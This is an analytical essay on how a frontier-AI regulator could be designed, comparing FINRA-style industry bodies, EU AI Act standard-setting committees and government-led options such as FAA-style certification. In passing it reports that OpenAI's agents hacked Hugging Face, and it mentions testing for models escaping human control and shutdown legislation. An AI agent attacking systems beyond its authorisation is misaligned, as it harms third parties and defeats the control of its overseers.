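Under the proposals, industry would fund the body and the federal government would oversee it, but most contain little detail on how the body would govern itself. Thomas changed his mind between April and July about votes, funding and the supervisor. In the table, CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that evaluates frontier models.

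| | Thomas, April | Google, June | Hassabis, July | Bessent plan, July | Thomas, end of July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Companies above thresholds such as computing power, revenue and research spending | Companies that have developed a frontier model | Labs whose models reach set benchmarks, voluntary at first | Not reported | Companies with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations |
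| Who votes | Each member, through its own board seat | Not specified | Not specified | Not reported | Members elect the industry governors |
| Who sits on the board | One governor per firm, plus independents | Independents and industry, in no stated ratio | Independent technical experts and open-source representatives, among others | Not reported | Independents, with two or three more seats than industry |
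| Who pays | AI labs | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear | Companies that supply computing power |
| Who supervises | A new agency | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, among others | Federal government, no agency named | SEC | An agency built around CAISI |
| When rules bind | After Congress acts | No date | Once the tests have proved themselves | Not reported | After Congress acts, with a voluntary start possible |

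The last row matters because a body without binding rules can't stop undercutting. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that labs voluntarily share models for up to 30 days before release. The review would become compulsory for the US market once the body had shown its assessments to be "effective and robust", but he does not say who would decide that. The labs would help develop the first tests, and a lab that wanted to delay compulsory review could keep finding faults in them. Kahn reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with volunteers but asked for a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

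Google also proposes starting with lighter requirements. Until the FARO had agreed technical standards, independent auditors would check each year whether a lab had followed its own published safety framework, so a lab whose rules were too weak could still pass. Audits against common standards would come later, but Google gives no date for them.

Thomas's rules would become binding once Congress passed a statute and the supervisor approved them. In July he proposed an interim step that needs no new law. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, with protection from antitrust claims. The group would write testing guidelines, CAISI would approve them, and the government would buy AI only from companies that complied. This would put real pressure only on labs that want federal contracts.

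### Who gets a vote in Thomas's design

Thomas would initially require any company to join if it maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating point operations (individual arithmetic steps). In July, only a handful of models on the market had passed that threshold. He accepts that it measures the scale of training and not what a model can do. He would have the supervisor update the threshold and eventually replace it with a capability test, without a vote by the members. The supervisor could also require a company to join if it had clearly organised its affairs to stay below the threshold.

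In April Thomas proposed a board seat for every member firm. By July he preferred that members elect a smaller number of industry governors, because a governor who needs votes from several companies is less free to push a rule that suits only one. A seat for each firm would also make the board too large once it had enough independents to outnumber the firms' governors. If politics required it, he would let the founding companies hold individual seats temporarily, then switch to elections when membership passed a set number.

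Whether elections represent the smaller developers depends on the voting rule, which Thomas leaves open. Suppose twelve developers elect five industry governors, and the five candidates with the most votes win. If each developer can vote for five candidates, seven firms that agree on a list can fill every seat, but if each has only one vote, any three firms that back the same candidate are sure of a seat. A statute that promised elections without fixing the method could therefore leave almost half the members with no representative on the board.

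### Independent governors and the industry's veto

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. On a board with seven independents and five industry governors, a rule would need seven votes. The industry governors would have to persuade at least two independents to pass a rule, while the independents could pass one on their own if they all agreed.

The board would approve rules and decide disputes, but its technical staff would draft the rules. Thomas proposes this division to reconcile expertise with independence. Hassabis wants leading technical experts on the board. Thomas thinks governors need to understand AI, but he puts more weight on judgement and a willingness to challenge companies, and compares the ideal governor to an activist investor. Deeper expertise would come from staff, whose going rate he puts at about $1 million a year, and from company employees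 who would join the drafting committees temporarily. Those employees would keep the rules technically current, but they would then return to companies bound by those rules, so some of the risk of capture would move from the board to the drafting committees.

Thomas's method for choosing independent governors gives the industry more power than its share of seats does. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, who would each need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. The supervisor could veto a successful candidate but would not have to confirm one. The aim is to find independent people whom the companies respect. This is reasonable, because a board that the labs regard as ignorant would struggle to get information from them.

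On the twelve-member board, however, three industry governors could block every candidate. If they did so while three independents finished their terms, the board would have five industry governors and four independents, giving the industry a majority without persuading any independent. Thomas's July design has no rule for this deadlock. A statute could easily add one, by keeping governors in office until their successors arrived or by letting the supervisor fill a seat that had been empty for, say, ninety days.

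The first independent governors would have to be chosen differently, because there would be no sitting governors to approve them. Thomas suggests that Congress name them in the statute or set up a selection committee with members from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics. After that, governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. He considers this protection very important because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He thinks the private board would therefore be better insulated from the White House than any agency above it.

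### Companies that must obey without a vote

Compulsory membership doesn't give everyone bound by the rules a say in making them. Under Thomas's design, foreign developers would have to meet the body's standards for the US market but could not vote or hold board seats. He argues that foreign nationals could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests of cyber and biological abilities, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules.

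The law would reach foreign developers through American intermediaries. Cloud companies and firms that resell or deploy models could not offer a closed foreign model until the body had certified its US version. A determined individual could still get round the ban, but Thomas expects it to work better with businesses, which he says account for most of the use and much of the risk.

He defends the arrangement by pointing out that foreign companies already list on US stock exchanges under rules they had no part in writing. The comparison is partly fair, and governments routinely apply product rules to imports. But public agencies usually write those rules, whereas a foreign lab's American competitors would have a large part in writing these. A French or Canadian developer that thought a test unnecessarily favoured American models would have almost no protection except the supervisor's review.

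Open-weight models, which anyone can download, need different treatment because their developers may have no reason to comply. Thomas would put the duty to comply on the companies that deploy them. The supervisor would write the rules and could keep a register of cleared models, tested at public expense. A deployer would have to confirm, under penalty, that it had not weakened a model's safeguards or increased its dangerous abilities.

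A company that only deployed open-weight models would have no place in the industry body, but its competitors would not write its rules either. That is better than binding it to a code drafted by companies that sell closed models. Hassabis instead proposes putting open-source representatives on the board. His board would do better by the standard of the parental leave case, where the court asked whether each affected category was represented. Thomas's approach avoids the question by leaving the rules for such companies to a public authority.

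### Choosing the supervising agency

Thomas reviewed the existing agencies and found a drawback with each. The SEC has the most experience of supervising private regulators, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge tests for biological or cyber threats. He thinks the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission are too politically controversial. The Energy Department has no regulatory culture, the Treasury is too far from the technology, and Commerce tends to favour industry. A committee of several agencies would be cumbersome. A new agency would avoid these problems, but it would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up.

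In April he still chose the new agency, but by July he wanted to build the supervisor around CAISI, which already has much of the expertise. CAISI would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, and would keep testing models before release and coordinating with other agencies. Its standards development would remain at NIST, which does not regulate companies.

CAISI is currently a weak foundation. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had earlier replaced its first choice, Collin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Some members of the group planning SAFA think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. A supervisor could also be hard to staff if work at a frontier lab rules candidates out, as it did Burns.

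The SEC's advantage is also smaller than it may look. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises a self-regulatory organisation for the electricity grid, although Kahn described the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to such organisations and oversee them. The securities statute covers brokers and dealers, so Congress would presumably need to legislate for AI whichever agency it chose. It may therefore do better to choose a supervisor that can read a technical standard and find what is missing, since lawyers can learn the procedure for approving rules more quickly than they can learn to evaluate a model.

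### What an agency can do when the industry stalls

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is the power companies' own body and works under FERC. Google lists NERC as one of its models for the FARO, and Thomas borrows two features from it. NERC has a technical committee of industry experts that reports directly to its board, and he would create a similar committee of safety officers from each AI lab. These officers could warn the board about a danger without first persuading their chief executives. The body might also license them, which would give them a professional standing that did not depend on their employer.

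The other feature is FERC's power to order a standard on a specific problem. A private rule-maker has little reason to keep writing rules once it has met its basic legal duties, so someone else must be able to raise new subjects for it to address. According to Thomas, however, FERC cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC can add to, delete from or cancel the rules of the organisations it supervises.

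Thomas would give the AI supervisor both powers. It could request a rule by a deadline fixed in the statute, and write its own if the industry's answer was late or too weak. Australia's online safety law relies on a similar threat, which the eSafety Commissioner has carried out twice. This suggests that companies should take the threat seriously where the regulator has the staff to write a standard. If a thinly staffed CAISI were the supervisor, the labs might reasonably expect it to leave them alone.

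He also worries about a supervisor that interferes too much for political reasons. The statute would limit the subjects on which the supervisor could edit rules, and would require it to take public comment on its requests and give reasons for its decisions. Companies could challenge it in court. Each limit would protect the body from a hostile administration but also slow an agency trying to strengthen a weak rule.

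### Whether Congress can copy FINRA

An essay from the Cato Institute argues that the history of securities regulation is a reason not to copy FINRA. Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves in 1934. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door", ready for use but, he hoped, never needed. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve and change rules. Private regulators still did much of the daily work, but federal officials increasingly decided the rules.

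The essay predicts the same for an AI body. A body that can keep a company's main product off the market needs close supervision, which brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that a private regulator was supposed to avoid. The Constitution is another reason for supervision, since private bodies may not exercise coercive power without public control. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper on that problem.

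Thomas largely accepts close supervision. His design starts with roughly the arrangement that securities law eventually reached, in which an agency approves rules, hears appeals and can enforce the law itself. This supervision makes rulemaking slower. In April he wanted minor rules to take effect at once, but in July he said that the supervisor must approve all new rules, so it is unclear how much of the fast route would remain.

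The Cato essay also objects that the same body might write the tests, inspect the labs, judge disputes and decide which models could go on sale. It favours several smaller bodies, each attached to an agency that already understands the relevant risk. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. Technical organisations could compete to develop better tests, while CAISI set a minimum standard for all of them. A federal agency would either issue any order to suspend or exclude a model, or promptly review the order before it took effect.

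Specialised bodies would probably know more about biology or hacking than a general one. But a single frontier model poses several dangers, so its developer might need clearance from each body before release. It is also unclear which existing agency would supervise tests of whether a model escapes human control. If labs could choose between competing evaluators, they would have a reason to look for the most lenient. Compulsory membership of one body is meant to prevent this. The Cato essay acknowledges the risk and relies on the federal minimum to contain it.

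The two positions are closer on punishment than they first appear. In April, Thomas would have let the Frontier Model Forum suspend a model on its own. By July, he expected the industry body to handle inspections and lighter penalties, such as extra tests, and the supervisor to handle suspensions and large fines. The main remaining difference is that Thomas would still require every model to pass the body's safety evaluations before deployment. A failed evaluation may harm the company as much as a suspension, and prompt review by the supervisor would be useful in both cases.

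### Whether the board would serve the public

Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, made a different complaint about Google's FARO. The companies it would regulate would also help fund it, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. Google also wants that board to weigh safety against innovation and "speed to market in a global race". Gondwe fears that a company's release schedule could come to look like a national interest, so a regulator asking for more time would seem to be harming the country.

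Gondwe wants a board majority that represents the public interest, independently administered funding required by law, and limits on people moving between the regulator and the companies. The public would also see summaries of audit findings. Google's proposal would send the reports to the FARO in confidence, after giving each company a chance to correct problems and plan its remedies. Some secrecy is sensible when a report explains how to steal a model, but outsiders who can't read even a summary can't tell whether the auditors found anything.

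Thomas's July design meets some of these demands. Independent governors would hold a majority. A charge on companies that supply computing power, set within statutory limits, would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten to cut its budget. But Google is both a developer and a large supplier of computing power, so some of the body's income would still come from a company it regulates.

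An independent majority also wouldn't fully meet Gondwe's request. FINRA's definition of independence excludes people with business ties to a member, but it doesn't require anyone to represent users, workers or people at risk from an accident. Seven retired executives from other industries could meet that definition and still share the labs' view of how much risk is acceptable.

Defenders of a supervised body reply that capture threatens every kind of regulator and that this structure has more defences than most. The supervisor can refuse a rule, enforce the law directly and penalise the body for neglecting its duties. Members also have reasons to watch each other, since a lab that has paid for a strict test will want its rivals to face the same one. Thomas adds that an AI body might have only a dozen members, so officials and journalists could follow each one closely.

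The supervisor's veto is the strongest of these defences, and some evidence from Australia suggests that such a veto can work. Rivalry is less dependable, because companies that meet every month may learn to go easy on a competitor's model so that the competitor goes easy on theirs. Independent governors can resist such bargains, but they depend on staff to report them.

It may also matter whether the rules are written before every developer has joined. Thomas expects early participants in a voluntary body to shape norms that persist after the government recognises it, and he counts this as an incentive to join. In SAFA's case, that persistence could be a problem. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the plans, that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be part of SAFA's first round of evaluations and that its membership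 was still undecided. If Congress later made SAFA compulsory and kept its existing rules, every developer would have a vote on future rules but would start under standards that three companies had written. Requiring the new board to adopt each existing rule again, perhaps within a year, would give later members a say in those too.

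## The case for authorising only bodies that balance all affected interests

Supporters of a third view would authorise only bodies that balance the interests of everyone whom a safety rule protects or burdens, including users, workers, businesses that build AI into their products, and people in other countries. A body made up only of developers would fail this test even if every developer had a vote, because it would exclude everyone else affected. Supporters point out that when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, and the developer may lose little more than some goodwill.

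The case for requiring balance rests partly on fairness and partly on knowledge. Developers know how their models work, but a bank knows which of its payment systems would stop if a model went offline, and a union knows how managers actually use a program that rates staff. A committee that excludes businesses and workers who use or are affected by AI may write a rule that works in a laboratory but not in a workplace.

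A safety standard also has to set how much danger is tolerable, and expertise alone can't determine that. Biologists can estimate how much a model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus. Whether faster medical research justifies the added risk depends on what people value, and developers have a financial interest in accepting it because they earn money from a release.

The group affected by AI safety standards is so large that nobody can count what share of it a body represents. A law that requires bodies to balance all affected interests has to choose categories of interest instead, give each a place, and set rules for how their representatives reach a decision.

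### What a balance requirement can achieve

The simplest balance requirement is a cap on the share of seats any category can hold. Suppose a law sets the cap at a third, and a safety committee of twelve has four developers, four companies that use AI and four members for the public. No category can pass a rule alone, but the two kinds of company together hold eight seats, so if both want new models quickly, they can outvote the public every time. If workers' representatives replaced the companies that use AI, the majority might well go the other way. Whoever draws up the categories therefore has a lot of influence over the result, much as an official does under EU farm law when choosing the region.

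A committee can also work by consensus, revising a text until no important group strongly opposes it. This protects small groups better than voting does, because a union with one seat can hold up a text that it could never vote down. A company with one seat can do the same, though. The committee's chair usually judges when the remaining objections no longer matter, and can therefore have more influence than several ordinary members.

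Some rules focus on access. The World Trade Organization's principles for international standards include openness and transparency, and the guidelines for cooperation between the European Commission and Europe's standards bodies repeat them. But an open committee can still be unbalanced if only large companies can afford to send people.

The EU's general law on standards, Regulation 1025/2012, tries to deal with that problem by supporting four interests that need help to take part: small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. One organisation for each receives EU money and has a right to join the discussions, but none can vote on a standard. The regulation does not require balance, since industry can fill most of the other seats.

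### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The EU's AI Act applies this system to AI. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and other matters, which their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing. The standards apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in courts and schools, while the most capable general-purpose models have separate rules. JTC 21 is therefore indirect evidence about frontier safety, but it has faced the same mix of engineering and value judgements. No earlier harmonised standards had dealt explicitly with fundamental rights.

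Experts in JTC 21's working groups draft the text, speaking for themselves and their employers. Each country's standards body consults a committee at home and sends a delegation to vote. A finished draft goes out for public comment and then to a formal vote of the national bodies. The Commission then decides whether to give it legal effect.

Multinationals have an advantage in this arrangement because they can join the national body in every country where they have a branch. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the lobbying monitor Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes an anonymous expert who watched people from seven countries make very similar points and then realised they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader must present the position agreed at home, whatever their employer wants, but someone with the time to lead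 a delegation can also do a lot to shape that position.

The group found 143 people who said they worked on JTC 21 or whom others described as members. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13, or 9%, from civil society. The national committees for which the group could find figures looked similar. For example, two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

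Neither CEN nor CENELEC publishes a membership list, so the investigators searched mainly on LinkedIn. They saw no reason to think this skewed the result, which seems optimistic because consultants have more commercial reason than civil servants to advertise their work on a standard. They could not confirm every person's membership and acknowledged that the real numbers would differ.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) said there were more than 200 registered experts. It accepted that most were from industry and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that civil society had many more experts among them than in the committees for other safety laws.

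A year later, in a February 2026 reply to an inquiry, the European Commission described the committee quite differently. It cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, or different people may have answered; the Commission gave no response rate. The categories could also explain much of the gap, because a self-employed consultant with a technology company as a client could count as industry in one survey and as independent in the other.

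To meet a one-third cap on business members without anyone leaving, JTC 21 would need 91 more members from outside industry, based on the 2025 count and treating consultants as part of industry. But no official could enforce the cap at present. The platform that CEN and CENELEC use for JTC 21 records only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission told the inquiry that it held no documents showing the experts' other affiliations. Consultants also don't have to name their clients. A balance requirement therefore can't work without a disclosure rule.

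Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for such a rule in a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted standards committees to follow the rules on conflicts of interest and openness that apply to the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that anyone working for an AI provider would then have to stay away, and the committee would lose expertise it badly needs. That is a fair objection to adopting the conflict-of-interest rules in full, but it doesn't rule out letting a Microsoft employee take part while identified as one.

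The Commission also argued that publishing minutes and working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, private bodies with copyright in their work. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, said that important issues remained and asked whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness. She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the case page for the European Commission (2026) reply. The closure was not an endorsement of the existing practice, since the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed two days later.

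### A code for the most capable models

The AI Act relies on a code of practice for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build. The code is voluntary, and a provider can follow it to show that it meets its binding legal duties. Most of the Act's rules and the Commission's enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026 (Insider.gr's *Κομισιόν*).

Outsiders had more chance to comment on the code than on a typical standard, but providers had better access to its chairs. The Commission's AI Office invited model providers and national authorities to take part in the drafting. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the Commission reported 430 submissions. The chairs included the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, Yoshua Bengio and various academics. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that, around the time of the first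 draft in November 2024, providers had workshops with the chairs that no other group could attend.

The code was stricter than that access would lead one to expect. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, found that it requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, while the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse. They also warned that industry's part in writing standards, and the discretion that providers keep, could weaken the limits on AI agents. Independent chairs may have mattered more than equal numbers in the workshops. It is also possible that the providers had already adopted most of the measures, in which case the code changed little for them.

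Whether the drafting was fair enough depends partly on what the Commission does with the code. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened another inquiry and asked the Commission for its reasoning on whether to adopt the code through an implementing act, which would give it "general validity" across the EU (Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026)). A company can reasonably have less say over a voluntary code than over one it must obey. If the Commission adopted the code this way, groups that had only sent in comments would have a much stronger complaint about the closed workshops.

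### The standards are late

The Commission wanted the high-risk standards finished in 2025. It reviewed all the drafts that February and found problems with their scope, structure and level of technical detail. A year later none had legal effect, and *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) still described the standards needed to put the Act into practice as awaiting adoption. Lawmakers have meanwhile postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

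The best-documented delay came from a dispute over an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, rather than from the attempt to include everyone. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute held up work on quality management for more than a year. Large technology companies wanted to reuse the standard, but other experts thought it fitted the Act badly because it concerns how an organisation runs itself, while the Act regulates products. Some interviewees suspected that companies were content with the delay. The committee was slow even though business had most of the seats, and consensus gave companies the same power to delay work as everyone else.

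The Act lets the Commission bypass a stalled committee by writing "common specifications", its own technical rules, in place of missing or inadequate standards. The Commission said in February 2026 that it was not planning any, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. The European committee therefore has less reason to hurry than Australia's industry associations, which knew the regulator might take over.

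Some academics want the Commission to use the power now. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their "twin track" proposal, in which the standards bodies continue their work while the Commission develops common specifications through a more open and participatory process. This would at least put a public authority in charge of deciding who takes part. The Commission would also need officials with enough time and knowledge to run a second drafting process.

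In October 2026 the Commission proposed changing the EU's general rules on standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, clarify when it can use common specifications, and let other standards organisations help when the need is urgent. Standards bodies would have stronger duties to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and be open about their work. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree.

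Four years would still be far too long for a frontier safety rule. The proposal also asks bodies to include more people and finish sooner. That may be possible if deadlines are firm and somebody pays for the extra people to attend. Otherwise, a body under pressure can most easily save time by consulting less.

### An American design without industry money

In July 2026, soon after news of the Bessent plan, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, published an objection to the industry funding assumed in proposals modelled on FINRA. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) accepted that a FINRA-like body reporting to the SEC could be reasonable, but wanted a different design. Nguyen had been the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi the chief AI adviser at NIST.

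Critics of the usual funding plan compare it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They also doubt that FINRA's majority of public governors is enough protection, because the public members' own interests can change over time and pull the board away from public priorities.

Nguyen and colleagues propose splitting the work into three parts with separate funding. Only neutral funds from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results are comparable. Institutions with a record of serving the public would then evaluate the models. For example, RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, could be paired with a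 group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil and political rights.

An independent evaluator is of little use if a company can refuse to show it a model. The proposal therefore ties the companies' funding to access in multi-year agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Access would cover unreleased models that companies use internally.

Separating the funding is a good idea, but the proposal doesn't identify a source for the neutral funds. If Congress provided them, a hostile majority could cut them. A foundation could be steadier, though one whose wealth came from technology shares would raise the original concern again. Taken literally, the ban on industry money would also exclude all 54 company representatives in the JTC 21 count, because employers pay the company experts who draft European standards. Companies could still lend engineers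 to build the testing tools, but the specification writers' salaries would have to come from elsewhere.

Nguyen and colleagues also want reserved seats for public interest organisations and protected funding to assess effects on rights such as privacy. They argue that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. They don't say how many seats there should be or whether the holders would vote. The example of JTC 21 suggests that a statute should settle both, since the four organisations that EU law supports have had a guaranteed place for years but still have no vote.

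### What allied countries could claim

The same proposal would reserve seats for allied governments, mostly for practical reasons. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and a certificate they ignore is worth less to the companies that earn it. American developers also have to compete abroad with cheaper models built to other countries' standards.

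A more basic argument for foreign seats is that people in Seoul can be harmed when a safeguard fails in a model made in California, yet they have no vote for the Congress that would oversee its maker. The same argument applies to many countries that are not allies. A pandemic would probably do more damage in countries with weak health systems, few of which could offer the United States much in return for a seat. Giving seats only to allies is therefore easier to justify as diplomacy than as representation of everyone at risk.

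Security clearances, one of Thomas's reasons for denying foreign developers a vote, would be less of an obstacle for allied governments, many of which already handle shared secrets. The proposal's different levels of disclosure would also help. The body would publish unclassified ratings, give detailed findings to the lab concerned and keep the most dangerous details classified, so an allied representative could help decide what a rating means without seeing how to build a weapon.

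Britain's national standards body still takes part in European standard-setting after Brexit, and American and Chinese companies join through their European branches. But the Commission reportedly left ETSI, a third European standards body, out of the AI request because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. Governments that ask Washington for a voice may therefore have to defend limits on foreign influence at home.

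### The companies that use AI

Businesses that depend on AI have begun to organise as a separate interest. On 19 November 2026, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council (deployers are companies that use AI in their work). They complain that policy discussions have left them out. John Bailey, an adviser to the council, says one result is that AI companies must report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses using the model, which have to manage the danger (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*).

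A committee of developers could miss concerns like this. A developer might treat an incident report as a matter between itself and the government, while an airline would want to know about the incident that day. Bailey also warned that abruptly shutting down a faulty model could create new risks for companies that had built it into critical systems. A rule on shutdowns should probably address those risks, perhaps by requiring advance notice when a delay would be safe.

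However, deployers would not reliably take the public's side. They want warnings about failures, but they also want the service to keep running, and a company that has spent a year building its operations around a model may resist withdrawing it. The council also hopes to improve the public's opinion of AI. It has asked for more influence over policy, but Mills does not mention it asking for a place on a standards body. Even if it got one, passengers on an airline that uses AI would still need someone else to represent them.

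Seven giant companies are also an unrepresentative sample of AI users. JPMorgan already had another route into the discussion. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, spent the summer enlisting companies in an expanded industry group on AI risks, with outreach to more than 40 firms in banking, energy, water and other critical industries (CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*). A dentist who uses a chatbot to answer patients has no such route. The categories for deployers, workers and consumers would each need a test of whom their representatives speak for.

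### What a seat is worth

Taking part is expensive even when joining is free. A representative of the union confederation ETUC said that combining members' comments while attending JTC 21 meetings was a full-time job. Experts usually pay for their own travel, and one non-profit needed nine months to get access to documents. The EU pays ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards of every kind, and the consumer organisation ANEC gets €1.37 million. The Commission says the grants mostly cover these organisations' costs, but a union could not hire many frontier AI specialists at the salaries Thomas expects.

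Scarce money also determines which interests get attention. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while ECOS, the environmental organisation, seems to follow the work without joining the technical discussions. Questions about energy use are far from settled. In October 2026 the European Ombudsman closed an inquiry concerning general-purpose models (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

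Members who can afford to attend may still arrive after others have made the main choices. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the text. Most of the 11 AI documents that CEN and CENELEC had published by mid-2025 came from the international bodies ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The organisations with guaranteed places in Europe have no automatic right to take part in ISO and IEC, where industry is even more dominant.

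Some outsiders hold leadership positions as well as seats. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, runs the JTC 21 working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. Running a drafting group may give more influence than several votes, because the leader sets the agenda and has a large part in deciding when the group has reached consensus. Legislators who wanted balance could reserve some of these positions for outsiders, which would cost much less than filling half a committee with specialists.

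Balancing interests can't produce agreement when people want incompatible things. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, describes a dilemma that other commentators had identified. The AI Act leaves these bodies difficult questions of value, such as how much bias a system may have. They arguably lack the legitimacy to answer on their own authority, but they may wait forever for groups with opposing interests to agree. A frontier safety committee would face the same choice over how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Elected lawmakers could set that limit first and leave the committee to work out how to test for it.

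The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that who sits on a committee can affect whether anyone objects to a standard. The international standard treats risk as a matter for the organisation using it. An expert who worked on both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that this would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit, and that nobody had challenged the definition internationally until it came up in the European committee. The Commission then ruled the standard unsuitable because the AI Act is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European committee's wider membership and legal setting helped to expose the problem, but the power to refuse the standard lay with the Commission.

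## The case against giving any industry body the power to make rules

Some people would not let any industry body write binding AI safety rules, however balanced its membership, but they disagree about the alternative. One camp thinks only a government that answers to voters should decide how much danger the public must accept. Another would have officials set the basic requirements and license independent organisations to judge whether each company's safeguards are good enough. Commentators at the Cato Institute distrust licensing as well, and would rely on companies' public promises and on the agencies and courts that can already punish companies for breaking them.

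### Leaving the rules to government

A strict safety rule can keep a company's main product off the market, and a weak one can expose millions of people to a danger they didn't agree to. Supporters of public rule-making think anyone with this much power should answer to voters and courts. An industry body's governors don't face an election, even if they have no ties to the companies.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of this case in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Developers would have to submit their models for testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research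 that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

Amodei had previously supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices, because he thought the risks were too unclear to write good rules about. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much a model could do in cyberattacks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out that Amodei's proposed agency would have its blocking power from the first day, while Hassabis's industry-funded body would start with voluntary reviews. But Amodei would let private organisations do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them.

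OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) states the principle more strongly, saying that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, but its proposal would give the government less power. Once CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation centre, had enough staff, the most capable models would need its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release, and if it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could go ahead without penalty. If CAISI were short-staffed, some models would therefore be released without a government evaluation. By September OpenAI was also helping to plan SAFA, the standards body that is due to start without government oversight.

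Two House bills would keep government in charge of particular rules. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September, after OpenAI's agents hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. The bill would ask NIST to develop ways to discover and control AI agents, including guidelines on tracking them and verifying who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Since NIST does not regulate companies, another agency or law would have to make those guidelines binding. The AI Kill Switch Act would directly require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut them down. Congress can write such a simple rule itself, but it could hardly keep a list of biological tests up to date.

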